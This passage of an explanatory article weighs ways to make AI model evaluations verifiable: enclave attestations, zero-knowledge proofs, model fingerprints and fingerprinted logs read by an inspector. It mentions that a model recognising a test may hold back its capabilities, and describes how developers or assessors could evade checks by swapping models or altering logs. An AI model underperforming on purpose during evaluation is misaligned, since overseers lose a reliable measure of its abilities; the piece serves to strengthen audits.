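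|---|---|---|---|
| The scoring rule predates the results | Yes, with a dated log | Only with a commitment | Only with a commitment |
| This model produced these outputs | No | Yes, if the hardware is sound | Yes, for the version in the proof |
| The scoring code counted 52 successes | Only if someone reruns it | Yes | Yes, at a high cost for complicated code |
| Nobody ran the test at other times | No | No | No |
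| The elicitation was adequate | No | No | No |

### The tested model and the one on sale

A fingerprint identifies a file but doesn't show that the file is the June version the public will get. A developer could load an older, weaker model into the enclave and receive a genuine attestation, so someone has to check the deployed model separately.

The third stage of *Attestable Audits* does this by running the public service in an enclave too. Microsoft already sells something similar. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes an Azure service whose public policy lists the approved versions of the model, its software and its standing instructions. South and colleagues propose instead that a regulator pick a few past answers at random and require the developer to prove that the tested model could have produced them. This takes much less work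 than proving every answer, but it provides evidence only about the answers picked.

Song tries to make such checks practical by proving a random sample of the steps behind each answer. By default, a provider could falsify just under half of the computation and still pass. This tolerance is strict enough to catch a provider swapping in a smaller model, but not subtler changes. Lowering it to 10% would make each proof take roughly 6.6 times as much computation. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its full proofs so far cover only small models.

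The two fingerprints will sometimes differ for good reasons. For example, an assessor may test a "helpful-only" version that the public never gets. The developer then has to show how the two versions are related. The compression stage in *Attestable Audits* suggests one way to do this. An enclave could perform the extra training and sign the model's fingerprints from before and after it. Filters, tools and standing instructions also need fingerprints.

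None of this fixes a bad test, and South and colleagues concede that an attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". If the faulty grading script runs inside the enclave and counts 35 successes, the chip will sign that number. If the model recognises the test and holds back, the attestation will accurately record its cautious answers. An assessor can also draw the wrong conclusion from a proven number, for example by treating a low success rate against phones as evidence about web servers.

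### Keeping the logs instead

Full logs cost little to store. At about four characters per token, the 200 transcripts would take up 16 megabytes. Computer records and tool outputs might raise this to several gigabytes, which would still cost only a few dollars a year. The main expense is the inspector's time. At half an hour per transcript, reading all 200 would take 100 hours, while reading a random sample of 40 would take 20.

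Logs also let an inspector find faults that the technical tools would miss. A person reading the 148 failures might notice correct answers that the script rejected, or see that the assessor gave up after one prompt. If an enclave releases only a total, the inspector has no transcripts to read. The enclave could instead encrypt the transcripts so that only the inspector can open them, but the developer and the assessor would both have to agree to this beforehand.

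The assessor can alter ordinary logs. Filing a cryptographic fingerprint of the logs with the regulator on the day testing ends takes almost no effort and makes any later change detectable. It doesn't expose transcripts that somebody invented or deleted before filing. To catch those, the inspector can compare the assessor's logs with the developer's server records, or rerun a few attempts on a preserved copy of the model. These checks won't work well if the assessor and the developer both want the same false result. In that case, running the test in an enclave on a neutral company's servers may be worth the trouble.

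For most certificates today, a committed plan, fingerprinted logs and an inspector who reads some of them would provide more assurance for the money than a zero-knowledge proof. An enclave makes the most sense when the questions must stay secret from the developer, or when the developer won't give up control of the weights.
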